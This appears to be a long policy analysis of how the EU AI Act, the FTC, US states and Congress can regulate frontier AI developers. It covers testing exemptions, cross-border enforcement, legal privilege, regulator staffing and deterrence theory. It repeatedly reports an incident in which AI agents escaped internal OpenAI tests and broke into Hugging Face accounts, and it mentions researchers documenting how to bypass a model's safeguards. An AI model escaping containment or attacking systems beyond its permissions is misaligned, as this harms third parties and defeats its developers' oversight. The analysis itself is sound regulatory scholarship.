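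The temporary bans had more effect than the fines. Italy's first ban, Brazil's order, the Grok blocks and the Fable 5 order each ended within two months, after the company had changed its product or practices. A company whose product is offline loses customers every day, so it has a reason to settle quickly rather than challenge the order in court. Italy's fine came 19 months after its first ban, and a court annulled the fine 16 months later.

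Officials imposed those bans quickly because they could see the harm or believed they could demonstrate it. Anyone could look at Grok's pictures, and Amazon's researchers had written down how to get past Fable 5's safeguards. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from tests inside OpenAI, and by early December no authority had ordered the company to change how it runs those tests.

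## How far the law reaches

OpenAI's tests may fall outside the AI Act, which gives the European Commission its powers over AI models. The Act exempts some research and testing, and lawyers disagree about whether a developer keeps the exemption after its agents escape. If it does, the Commission can't penalise OpenAI or Anthropic for much of what happened in the summer of 2026.

### The argument that testing is exempt

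Article 2 of the AI Act applies the law to companies "placing" general-purpose models "on the market" in the EU. For AI systems such as chatbots, it also covers "putting into service", which can include a company's own use. A developer can therefore argue that running a model internally doesn't bring it under the Act.

The definitions in Article 3 support this. A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. OpenAI apparently did not supply anyone in the EU with the model most involved in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's report, an "internal-only research model" had the "broadest confirmed role".

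Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The duties in Article 55, including reporting serious incidents, apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. If OpenAI's internal model never met the definition, these duties didn't apply to it, so OpenAI can't have broken them.

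Article 2(6) also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but this exemption would probably help OpenAI less. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads it narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from research to develop a product. By this comparison, building a deliberately flawed model to study the flaw is scientific research, while improving a model for sale is not. An escape also suggests that the conditions weren't controlled. A developer could reply that scientific research is a broader category in EU privacy law, where it includes privately funded work and technological development.

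According to Constantin, some lawyers say the research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts haven't agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before release.

### The Commission's reply

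The Commission has given two different answers on whether the Act applies during testing. One official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said much the same (AFP, via The New Indian Express). But the Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that view, a developer could break the Act during testing even if no model escaped.

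The argument from escape makes practical sense, since people in the EU need protection from an attack whether or not the attacking model is for sale. But the Act's wording gives it limited support, because an agent that breaks into a company's servers isn't being supplied to a customer. The Commission could point out that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in "real world conditions", and that the agents were acting in the real world once they escaped. However, *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, and an accidental attack hardly fits that description.

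Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, may help the Commission more. It says the duties on models don't apply to "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Agents that break into other people's accounts arguably do affect those people's rights. But a court can use a recital only to interpret the articles, not to override them, and the same recital says the duties begin once a model is on the market.

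Pistillo argues that the Act could also cover a model because of the company's own use of it. A developer that gives a model tools and permissions has built an AI system around it. If the developer then uses that system for its own work in the EU, it has arguably put the system into service. Under Recital 97, a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market. OpenAI's internal model might therefore fall under the Act if, for example, staff in Dublin were using it. But this argument applies only once a company starts using a model internally, and Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) probably exempts testing before then. A summary by his employer, Apollo Research, says the exempt period also includes pre-training and later improvements to the model.

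### The duty to reduce risks from development

The Commission's claim that duties last for a model's whole life relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their most capable models. The word "development" would add little if developers could ignore everything that happened before release. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, and they can know this before training ends. According to commentary on Lexis+, the Commission's guidance links some duties to the development stage.

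This argument works well for models that a company sells in the EU, because the company can't properly assess such a model without considering how it behaved in testing. It is much weaker for a model that never goes on sale, and Pistillo warns against confusing the two cases.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models could narrow the gap. Under them, later versions that a developer builds from the same large pre-training run count as one model. If OpenAI's internal research model came from the same run as a model in ChatGPT, the Commission could say that OpenAI had already placed it on the market. It isn't clear whether the two models came from the same run.

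This approach could also help a developer delay compliance. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, according to itm.nrw (2025). A company could argue that a recent version built from an old training run is still the old model and so gets the later deadline.

The Commission has already acted as if the Act covers at least some escapes. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code. OpenAI would not have had to report the incident if the Act exempted everything that happened in the test.

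### The gap that four legislators see

Four members of the European Parliament disagree with the Commission: Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak, Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act. They argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected", The New Indian Express reports.

Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* reports a call for an AI Liability Act that would make it easier for people and businesses to claim compensation. The European Commission proposed AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. New rules could give developers a financial reason to contain their agents, but victims would still have to discover an agent's attack and identify its developer. The rules also wouldn't by themselves give the AI Office access to a model that is still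 being tested.

Benifei's involvement is a reason to take the gap seriously, but he and his colleagues are also campaigning for a new law. A court would give more weight to the Act's text and purpose than to what one of its negotiators said two years later. Benifei had told Soares in September that the AI Office could obtain access to models and restrict or recall dangerous ones "placed on the EU market". His later position is consistent with this, because the disputed models may never have been placed on that market.

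The EU has also updated its general Product Liability Directive, and the new rules are due to apply from 9 December 2026. Gori points out that manufacturers can defend themselves by arguing that a product left their control against their will. The developer of an escaped agent might try that defence, and a court would then have to decide whether the developer should have done more to prevent the escape.

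### What a court would have to decide

No court has yet ruled on any of this. A company can answer the Commission's questions without accepting that the Act covers its tests. The dispute would most likely reach the EU's General Court if the Commission imposed a fine or ordered a change. The judges might have to decide:

- whether the developer was still testing the model or had already started using it for its own work;
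- whether an internal model is legally separate from a related model on sale in the EU;
- whether an escape ends the exemption for testing;
- whether the duty to reduce risks from development covers a model that the company never releases;
- whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct before 2 August 2026, when Article 101 took effect.

The dates matter because the Hugging Face attack took place in July. OpenAI could argue that the EU can't penalize it retrospectively. The Commission could reply that the duties already applied and that some failures, such as a missing report, continued into August.

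The Commission would have its strongest case against a developer whose escaped agents ran on a model already on sale in the EU, because it could rely on Article 55 without having to show that an attack amounts to placing a model on the market. A case about a model that OpenAI had not released would be much riskier, and losing it would confirm the gap the four legislators describe.

### The FTC's test

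The FTC Act covers business conduct in general, so it applies whether or not a model was on the market. But to win a case, the FTC normally has to show that the conduct was deceptive or unfair. A company deceives consumers if its statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. Conduct is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

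The FTC's unfairness power protects consumers, so it is an awkward fit for an attack on another company. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers before, and Hugging Face's users might also qualify if the attack harmed them. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the agency to use this power against a hotel group whose weak security had let hackers steal guests' card details. But those guests were Wyndham's own customers, while people harmed by OpenAI's agents may never have used an OpenAI product, so the FTC would be making a newer argument.

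The FTC could also have trouble writing an order specific enough to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to have a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague. An order to keep agents "safely contained" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to specify the precautions, which is difficult when developers are still working out which ones are effective.

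The FTC Act also mostly excludes genuine nonprofits. The FTC can demand METR's files as evidence about OpenAI, but it probably couldn't sue METR for unfair or deceptive practices.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on indirect pressure. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify objectionable laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and asked the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers.

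The order also called for a bill to replace many state AI laws with a national standard, while keeping state laws on child safety. Congress can override state laws this way, but it had already declined to twice in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December congressional leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. Democratic control of Congress from January makes such a law less likely, unless it includes strong federal rules in exchange.

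The order has had little visible effect on state laws about frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, New York kept its RAISE Act, and Illinois passed a stricter law. The administration had more success in Colorado, over a law about discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued to block that law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. The state legislature replaced the law with a narrower one the following month. Colorado had already postponed the original law and was considering changes, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the process.

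Without an Act of Congress, the federal government has to rely on arguments that a court may reject. It can argue that one state is regulating business across the whole country, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, even though it mostly affected farmers elsewhere. A free speech argument could be more dangerous to SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report on how they moderated content, finding that they probably compelled speech. A developer could argue that having to publish its views on catastrophic risk is also compelled speech.

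Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is less exposed to these attacks because it rests on consumer-protection and nuisance laws that apply to every business. A federal statute that displaced only AI laws might not affect his case.

### Enforcement across borders

A regulator can fine a foreign company and still have no way to collect the money. American courts generally won't enforce another country's penalties. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. European privacy authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million in total, but the company has no office in the EU and is not known to have paid.

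The AI Act is easier to enforce against the leading American AI developers because they have European subsidiaries and customers. Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* notes that the Act imposes duties on companies' authorised representatives. Article 54 generally requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep documents for the AI Office and cooperate with it. The Commission could also collect a fine from a company's assets in Europe.

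A regulator can still struggle to get evidence held abroad, even when the company has a local presence. If OpenAI keeps its test records in California, the Commission can fine it for withholding them but can't send officials to search its offices there. Smaller countries have less to threaten a company with, because a developer with few local customers or staff might prefer to leave than comply with an expensive order.

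### Trade secrets and redactions

Trade secrecy usually limits what the public sees more than what a regulator can obtain. The Commission and the FTC can demand a company's secrets but normally can't publish them. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they must publish. Developers have to explain the nature of each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

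OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack voluntarily, so it had more freedom over what to disclose. Senator Hawley complained that it had redacted important details about the internal model involved in most of the attack activity. Some redactions may have been sensible, since a full description could help hackers or competitors. But outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction protected the public or only saved OpenAI from embarrassment. If the missing details included the model's origins, they could also help settle whether the AI Act covers the model.

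A binding demand could give an authority the missing details without making them public. A congressional committee has more freedom to publish, because the Constitution protects members from being sued over what they disclose in their legislative work. It could publish a trade secret if it thought the public interest justified it.

### Legal privilege

Legal privilege can keep documents from the authority itself. In the United States, a company can generally withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, as well as material it prepared for expected litigation. But under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), privilege protects the communication and not the underlying facts. OpenAI might be able to withhold a lawyer's notes of an interview with an engineer, but the engineer would still have to say when he first saw the agents' message boards if an enforcer asked him under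 oath. Ordinary logs of what the agents did aren't privileged either.

It is harder to tell whether incident reports are privileged. After customers' data was stolen in a 2019 hack of the bank Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from a security firm. A judge ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because it would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. A frontier developer that investigates a model's escape mainly to fix its safeguards could lose a claim of privilege for the same reason.

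The rules on lawyer-client privilege also differ between authorities. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice protects advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not from a company's own staff lawyers. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could demand a memo written by OpenAI's lawyers in San Francisco that the FTC couldn't obtain. Congressional committees claim that they can override the privilege, although the Supreme Court assumed in *Mazars* that witnesses keep it.

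Most American courts hold that if a company voluntarily shows privileged material to one authority, it loses the protection against everyone else. If OpenAI gave its lawyers' account of the attack to the FTC to show goodwill, California could probably demand the same document for its lawsuit.

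## Whether regulators lack the means or the will

Legal doubts can't explain every unused power. The European Commission could evaluate a model already on sale in the EU without settling whether the AI Act covers testing, and a Senate committee could have subpoenaed OpenAI's incident logs in September 2026. Authorities may lack the means to act, because they don't have enough staff, technical expertise or money, or they may lack the will, because using a power has political or economic consequences that officials want to avoid.

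A legislature or regulator that lacks the means should use its powers more as it gains staff and expertise, while one that lacks the will should use them when politics favors it, whatever its staffing. The kinds of powers that go unused also help distinguish the two explanations. Evaluating a model takes scarce technical skill but offends few people, so a shortage of means should show up there first. Imposing a large fine takes less technical skill but can start a trade dispute, so it is a better test of will.

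A lack of means and a lack of will are hard to separate completely, because politicians set regulators' budgets. A regulator may be short of staff because the government never wanted it to do much.

### Staff and budgets

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the EU's AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. In October, The New Indian Express put the figure at around 125. Departures or a different way of counting temporary staff could explain the gap.

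Only some of these people work on frontier models. Soares gives 38 for the AI safety team and 34 for the regulation and compliance team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that put the AI safety unit at about 40. The figures of 38, 36 and 40 probably refer to the same team, which would mean that between a quarter and a third of the office works on AI safety. The share of technical staff could be lower, since some of the team may be lawyers or policy specialists.

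The 38-person expansion of the office that AP reported in July was only a Commission proposal, according to Soares, and depends on the EU's 2027 budget. October's figure of 125 therefore can't include these posts, which are also separate from the 38 people already in the AI safety team. If the EU funds and fills every post, the office will have between 163 and 183 staff. Eight think tanks asked the Commission for a much larger increase, from 36 people on enforcement now to 160 by 2030, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports.

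Other bodies are hard to compare with the AI Office, because most of them have many other duties.

| Body | Approximate size | What the staff cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 125 to 145 people in 2026 | AI only; about 40 work on AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in 2025 | AI only, without legal powers |
| US Federal Trade Commission | About 1,300 people and $425 million in 2024; its chairman planned in 2025 to cut staff to about 1,100 | Competition and consumer protection across the economy, with a small technology office |
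| A US congressional committee | Usually several dozen people, divided between the parties | Everything in the committee's remit, with few technical specialists |

In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 staff and gave it technical advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some of the same work.

The companies can spend far more than the UK institute. OpenAI's review of possible incidents reportedly costs $500,000 a day, so about six months of it would cost as much as the institute spends in a year.

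Still, a small team can do a lot if it has the right skills and access. The METR and Redwood Research review of the Hugging Face attack needed only three researchers. A good tip can also save months of searching, and AP notes that the Commission has launched a tool that lets technology workers report illegal conduct confidentially.

### How information turns into control

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) why the right to decide may be worth little without information. In a firm, a manager has the right to choose a project, but a subordinate may know more about the options. They called the manager's right "formal authority" and effective control over the choice "real authority". In AI oversight, the overseer is in the manager's position and the developer is in the subordinate's, and the choice might be which safeguards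 to use when testing agents.

Each side tries to find out which option it would prefer. The overseer succeeds with probability E and the company with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

- The overseer is informed and chooses its own preferred option. The probability of this is E.
- Only the company is informed. It proposes the option it likes best, and the overseer agrees because it can't identify a better one. The probability of this is (1-E)e.
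- Neither is informed, and nothing goes ahead. The probability of this is (1-E)(1-e).

Suppose E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The overseer decides 20% of the time, the company decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72% of the time, and nothing happens in the other 8%. If better staffing raises E to 0.6, the overseer decides 60% of the time and the company's share falls to 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, without any change in the law. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured E or e for a real AI regulator.

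In this model, an overseer might also choose to remain poorly informed because its interests are close to the company's. Suppose it gains B from its own preferred option and αB from the company's, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Becoming informed is then worth B(1-eα) to the overseer, before the cost of staff. If e is 0.9, that is 0.28B when α is 0.8 and 0.82B when α is 0.2. An overseer that trusts the company therefore has much less reason to hire experts, so regulators can lack the means to act because of an earlier political judgement that developers would mostly behave well.

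Closer oversight can also discourage the company from investigating. What the company learns affects the choice only when the overseer is uninformed, so raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the company's incentive to investigate. If e fell to 0.7 as a result, both sides would be uninformed 12% of the time, compared with 4% if e stayed at 0.9. The effect on AI developers may be small, because they also need to understand their models to sell them.

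The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. Aghion and Tirole assume that nothing happens when neither side is informed, but a frontier developer can usually go ahead unless somebody stops it. It would then get its way whenever the overseer is uninformed, which is 80% of the time when E is 0.2 and 40% when E is 0.6. The overseer also gets much of its information from the company, which can withhold or distort it, and courts can overturn the overseer's decision.

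The overseer in the model always acts on what it knows, whereas a real regulator may know that a safeguard is inadequate and still do nothing. If a regulator with an E of 0.6 acts on its knowledge only 30% of the time, it has control in 18% of cases. A regulator with an E of 0.2 that always acts has control in 20%. Hiring experts therefore achieves little if their superiors won't act on the advice.

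### Pressure from Washington

The most direct evidence of weak will comes from an EU official who admitted anonymously to AFP that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers on American companies because Europe depends on American technology (The New Indian Express). This was only one person's view, but it went against the Commission's public position, and the official had little to gain by inventing it.

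The United States has threatened retaliation over European technology rules since at least February 2025, when President Trump signed a memorandum against foreign fines and taxes on American companies. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the EU's technology fines at more than $7 billion in two years. The pressure extends beyond Europe. In April 2026, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told Congress that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea and Australia as well as the EU (The Korea Times, 2026).

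The dispute worsened in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. The next day Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". According to The Straits Times' *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*, he promised a "substantial" tariff and an immediate investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which allows the US to retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair.

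Trump appears not to have followed through on the investigation. On 28 November a Townhall opinion column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to open it formally. On 25 November the US proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, but The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* says these responded to excess manufacturing capacity, not technology fines. The US could raise the rate to 20% if it found consultations or the EU's existing commitments unsatisfactory. Hearings on the tariffs start on 25 January 2027, around the time the Commission may be deciding whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. No known American proposal ties the tariffs to the AI Act, but EU officials could reasonably worry about the timing.

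Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, told the Financial Times in October that European companies could suffer devastating retaliation if Brussels restricted their American competitors, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Ambasadorul SUA avertizează UE cu privire la ”represalii devastatoare*.

These threats have not stopped the EU from enforcing its older laws. The EU and the US agreed a trade deal in July 2025, and by December the Commission had fined X and opened competition cases over how Alphabet and Meta used AI in their platforms. Greer said he was "disappointed", according to Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). The Commission then fined Google despite further warnings. ITIF, an American think tank that supports retaliation, complained in its statement *Trump admin is right to use Section 301* (2026) that EU policymakers "either don't listen or don't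 care".

The EU has been more willing to give way on rules that had not yet taken effect. European officials told Semafor that they were delaying or easing some of these, and the EU has since postponed several, including the AI Act's high-risk rules. American pressure was only one reason, as European companies and governments also worried about competitiveness. But according to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, the commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

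### Self-policing and election money

Uuk notes that Trump also opposes binding rules at home and has called the idea that AI threatens human survival a "hoax". On 29 September 2026 he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord created no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

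The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee supervise the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. A company can therefore choose an auditor it finds convenient, and no official can punish it simply for breaking the accord.

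The accord shows that the administration prefers promises to general rules, but it doesn't show that the administration is unwilling to use its power. The administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, and its FTC confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic the day after the companies signed the accord. The administration seems to object mainly to standing rules that would limit the whole industry, and much less to case-by-case action that it controls.

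The AI industry also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Its rival, Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules and says it spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that CNBC counted about $78.5 million in spending on federal candidates in filings up to 20 October. The totals differ partly because CNBC's count stopped two weeks before the election and left out state races.

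These sums are far larger than what the companies spent on directly lobbying the federal government, at least in earlier years. In 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000.

The networks concentrated on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost 39% to 35% after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other politicians might conclude that regulating AI is risky, but OpenAI employees protested after the race, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

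The results don't suggest that the money bought much protection from regulation. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates and 41 won, but many were running in safe seats. Public First backed 17 candidates and ten won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

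Election spending explains missing laws better than it explains unused powers. A new federal law must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents have many chances to stop it. In the House, one committee chair can often issue a subpoena alone. Fear of a well-funded opponent might still discourage a chair from doing so, but there is no direct evidence that this fear protected OpenAI in 2026. The side that wanted stricter rules also spent more.

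### Reasons to hold back

An authority may also have good reasons not to use a power. The science is uncertain, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and experts haven't agreed on when a model is too dangerous to sell. A regulator that withdrew a model on weak evidence could lose in court and find it harder to act the next time.

Mistakes are also harmful. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off customers who were using the models to find and fix flaws in their own software, and Fable 5 was less useful for harmless coding when it returned. Failing to stop a dangerous model could do far more harm, some of which might be irreversible, but this justifies a ban only if the regulator has some evidence that the model is dangerous.

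Competition with China is another common argument against regulation. Puzder told the Financial Times that Europe should stop trying to block things while the West is in a race with China over AI. If a Western government restricts an American model, some users may turn to Chinese models whose weights they can download, and no regulator can recall those copies. Uuk reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen takes the opposite view of regulation in general, arguing that good rules create the trust that innovation depends on.

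Cooperation can also produce faster results than enforcement. OpenAI might have been less open with the US testers who found flaws in ChatGPT Agent if it had expected a fine for each flaw. The Commission also prefers to start with dialogue, but dialogue works better if companies believe the alternative is worse. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission before its powers took effect, arguing that the law's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

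These arguments for restraint apply much more strongly to bans and fines than to demands for information. Sending logs to a regulator takes some staff time and carries some risk of a leak, but it doesn't take a product away from anyone or help a Chinese competitor catch up. A regulator that is holding back because of uncertainty should therefore demand plenty of information, as the Commission has done. Uncertainty is a poorer explanation for why the Commission apparently hasn't ordered an evaluation, since an evaluation would reduce that uncertainty.

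### Cases that separate the explanations

Small bodies have acted quickly when they wanted to. Italy's Garante is authorised to employ only about 200 people for all its data protection work, yet within two weeks of the March 2023 ChatGPT bug it barred OpenAI from processing Italians' data. OpenAI's public privacy notices and the bug gave it enough to start without testing the model. When the AI Office sent its August requests, its compliance team had only about one person for each company asked about copyright and training data.

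The FTC demanded more from AI developers in 2026 than in 2023, even though its chairman had planned in the meantime to cut about 200 posts. If staffing were the main limit, the FTC should have become less active. The summer's incidents probably explain the increase, because they gave the agency's leaders a stronger legal reason and a political reason to act.

The House Judiciary Committee is an even clearer case. It had the power to subpoena OpenAI and other AI developers, and it used that power to ask about foreign speech rules, the subject its chairman cared about. Other committees with a stronger claim to jurisdiction over AI safety could have drafted similar subpoenas. They could have requested the logs without technical help, though they would have needed it to understand the answers.

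The Commerce Department was able to restrict Fable 5 within days of its release because senior officials wanted it to. More preparation might have given the order a firmer legal basis, but the department could act quickly without it.

A lack of means is a better explanation when it comes to testing. The Commission needs only a few lawyers to send a list of questions, but a serious evaluation needs people who can draw dangerous behaviour out of a model and computers that can keep the model secure. The AI Office is still building its own expertise and test facilities. The UK institute's early tests of Mythos show what more expertise can do, although its existing relationship with Anthropic also helped. But more staff wouldn't give the institute a legal power that Parliament hasn't created.

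EU politicians who want stronger enforcement blame a lack of both means and will. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, one of the four legislators who see a gap in the AI Act, criticised the Commission's working methods as too slow for AI and said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei told AFP that the AI Office has far too few staff, but he also asked the Commission to guarantee it political backing and operational independence.

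The coming year should provide a better test of the two explanations. If the AI Office gets its 38 posts and its testing capacity in 2027 and then starts ordering evaluations, a lack of means was probably holding it back. If it gets them and still relies on what developers offer, a lack of staff was not the obstacle. A delay in issuing fines would be harder to interpret, because the Commission could be avoiding a trade dispute or still preparing a case that could survive in court.

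## Whether a power can work without being used

A power may go unused because companies obey the law to avoid it. Similarly, a town that issues no speeding fines might have careful drivers or a lazy police force. Anyone who blames disuse on a lack of staff or will is assuming that the power has failed.

### The argument that rare use shows success

The argument has four steps:

1. A developer can foresee what an authority might do to it.
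2. It expects to lose more from the penalty than it would gain by breaking the rule.
3. It therefore complies before anyone orders it to.
4. The authority finds few breaches to punish, so it rarely uses its power.

If these steps hold, successful regulation leaves few penalties behind. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because penalties can be rare for other reasons.

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, called the mechanism the "rule of anticipated reactions" in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). A minister who expects parliament to reject a bill may never introduce it. In that case parliament has influenced the minister without holding a vote, so a historian who counts only votes will miss that influence.

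In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite turned this idea into advice for regulators. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the company keeps breaking the rules, the regulator moves up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking its licence. Most cases end at the base because companies know what is at the top, so a regulator with a very severe last resort can usually rely on persuasion. This works only if companies believe the regulator will escalate when they don't cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Act's powers as a similar series of escalating steps.

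Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, made a case for threats in *Agency Threats* (2011). When an industry is changing quickly, a regulator may not know enough to write a good rule. A warning letter or a speech can still change what companies do, and the regulator can easily drop the idea if it turns out to be wrong. The Commission's remark in September about recalling models was such a threat. One drawback is that threats are hard for companies to challenge in court.

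Some American cases fit the argument. Nvidia's chief executive sat for an interview after House Republicans threatened him with a subpoena, and OpenAI changed its restructuring plan while two attorneys general could still sue to block it. In both cases, officials wanted something specific and could plainly carry out the threat. One visible use of a power can also make later uses unnecessary. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, two weeks after a government order had led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline.

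### The argument that silence shows defeat

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up, as well as when they win a vote on it. One of their examples was a professor who means to criticise a policy at a faculty meeting but says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects no support. They later called such outcomes "nondecisions".

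The professor is also anticipating a reaction, so Friedrich's rule applies to those who hold a power as well as those subject to it. A developer may obey the law because it foresees a fine, but an official who expects a lawsuit or a trade dispute may never propose the fine.

Matthew Crenson studied this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring Indiana steel towns with dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962, although the company had said little in public about the issue. Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel's reputation for power had been enough to delay the law.

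Research on regulatory capture explains how a regulator can come to serve the industry it supervises. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often obtain the regulation they want, because each has far more at stake than an ordinary member of the public. A regulator may also adopt the companies' worldview because it depends on them for information. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think scholars diagnose capture too readily. They ask for evidence that a policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry deliberately worked to bring this about.

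Ayres and Braithwaite knew that friendly dialogue could lead to regulatory capture, so they proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and their own right to sue companies. The AI Act gives such groups no right to see a developer's replies or to sue in the Commission's place.

Both theories predict few penalties. The number of penalties depends on how many breaches companies commit, what share the regulator detects and what share of those it punishes. Suppose a well-deterred industry commits two breaches a year, and the regulator detects one and punishes it. A captured regulator might face 50 breaches a year, detect 20 and also punish only one. Outsiders can't tell these situations apart from the penalty alone, and they have no independent count of breaches inside AI companies. The Commission has also had its powers for only four months, so either theory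 would predict few penalties by now.

### How likely would a fine have to be?

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave economists their standard way of working out whether a penalty deters. A company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk will comply if the expected fine is greater than *G*, its gain from breaking the rule. The expected fine is the probability of a fine, *p*, multiplied by its size, *F*, so *p* must be greater than *G* / *F*.

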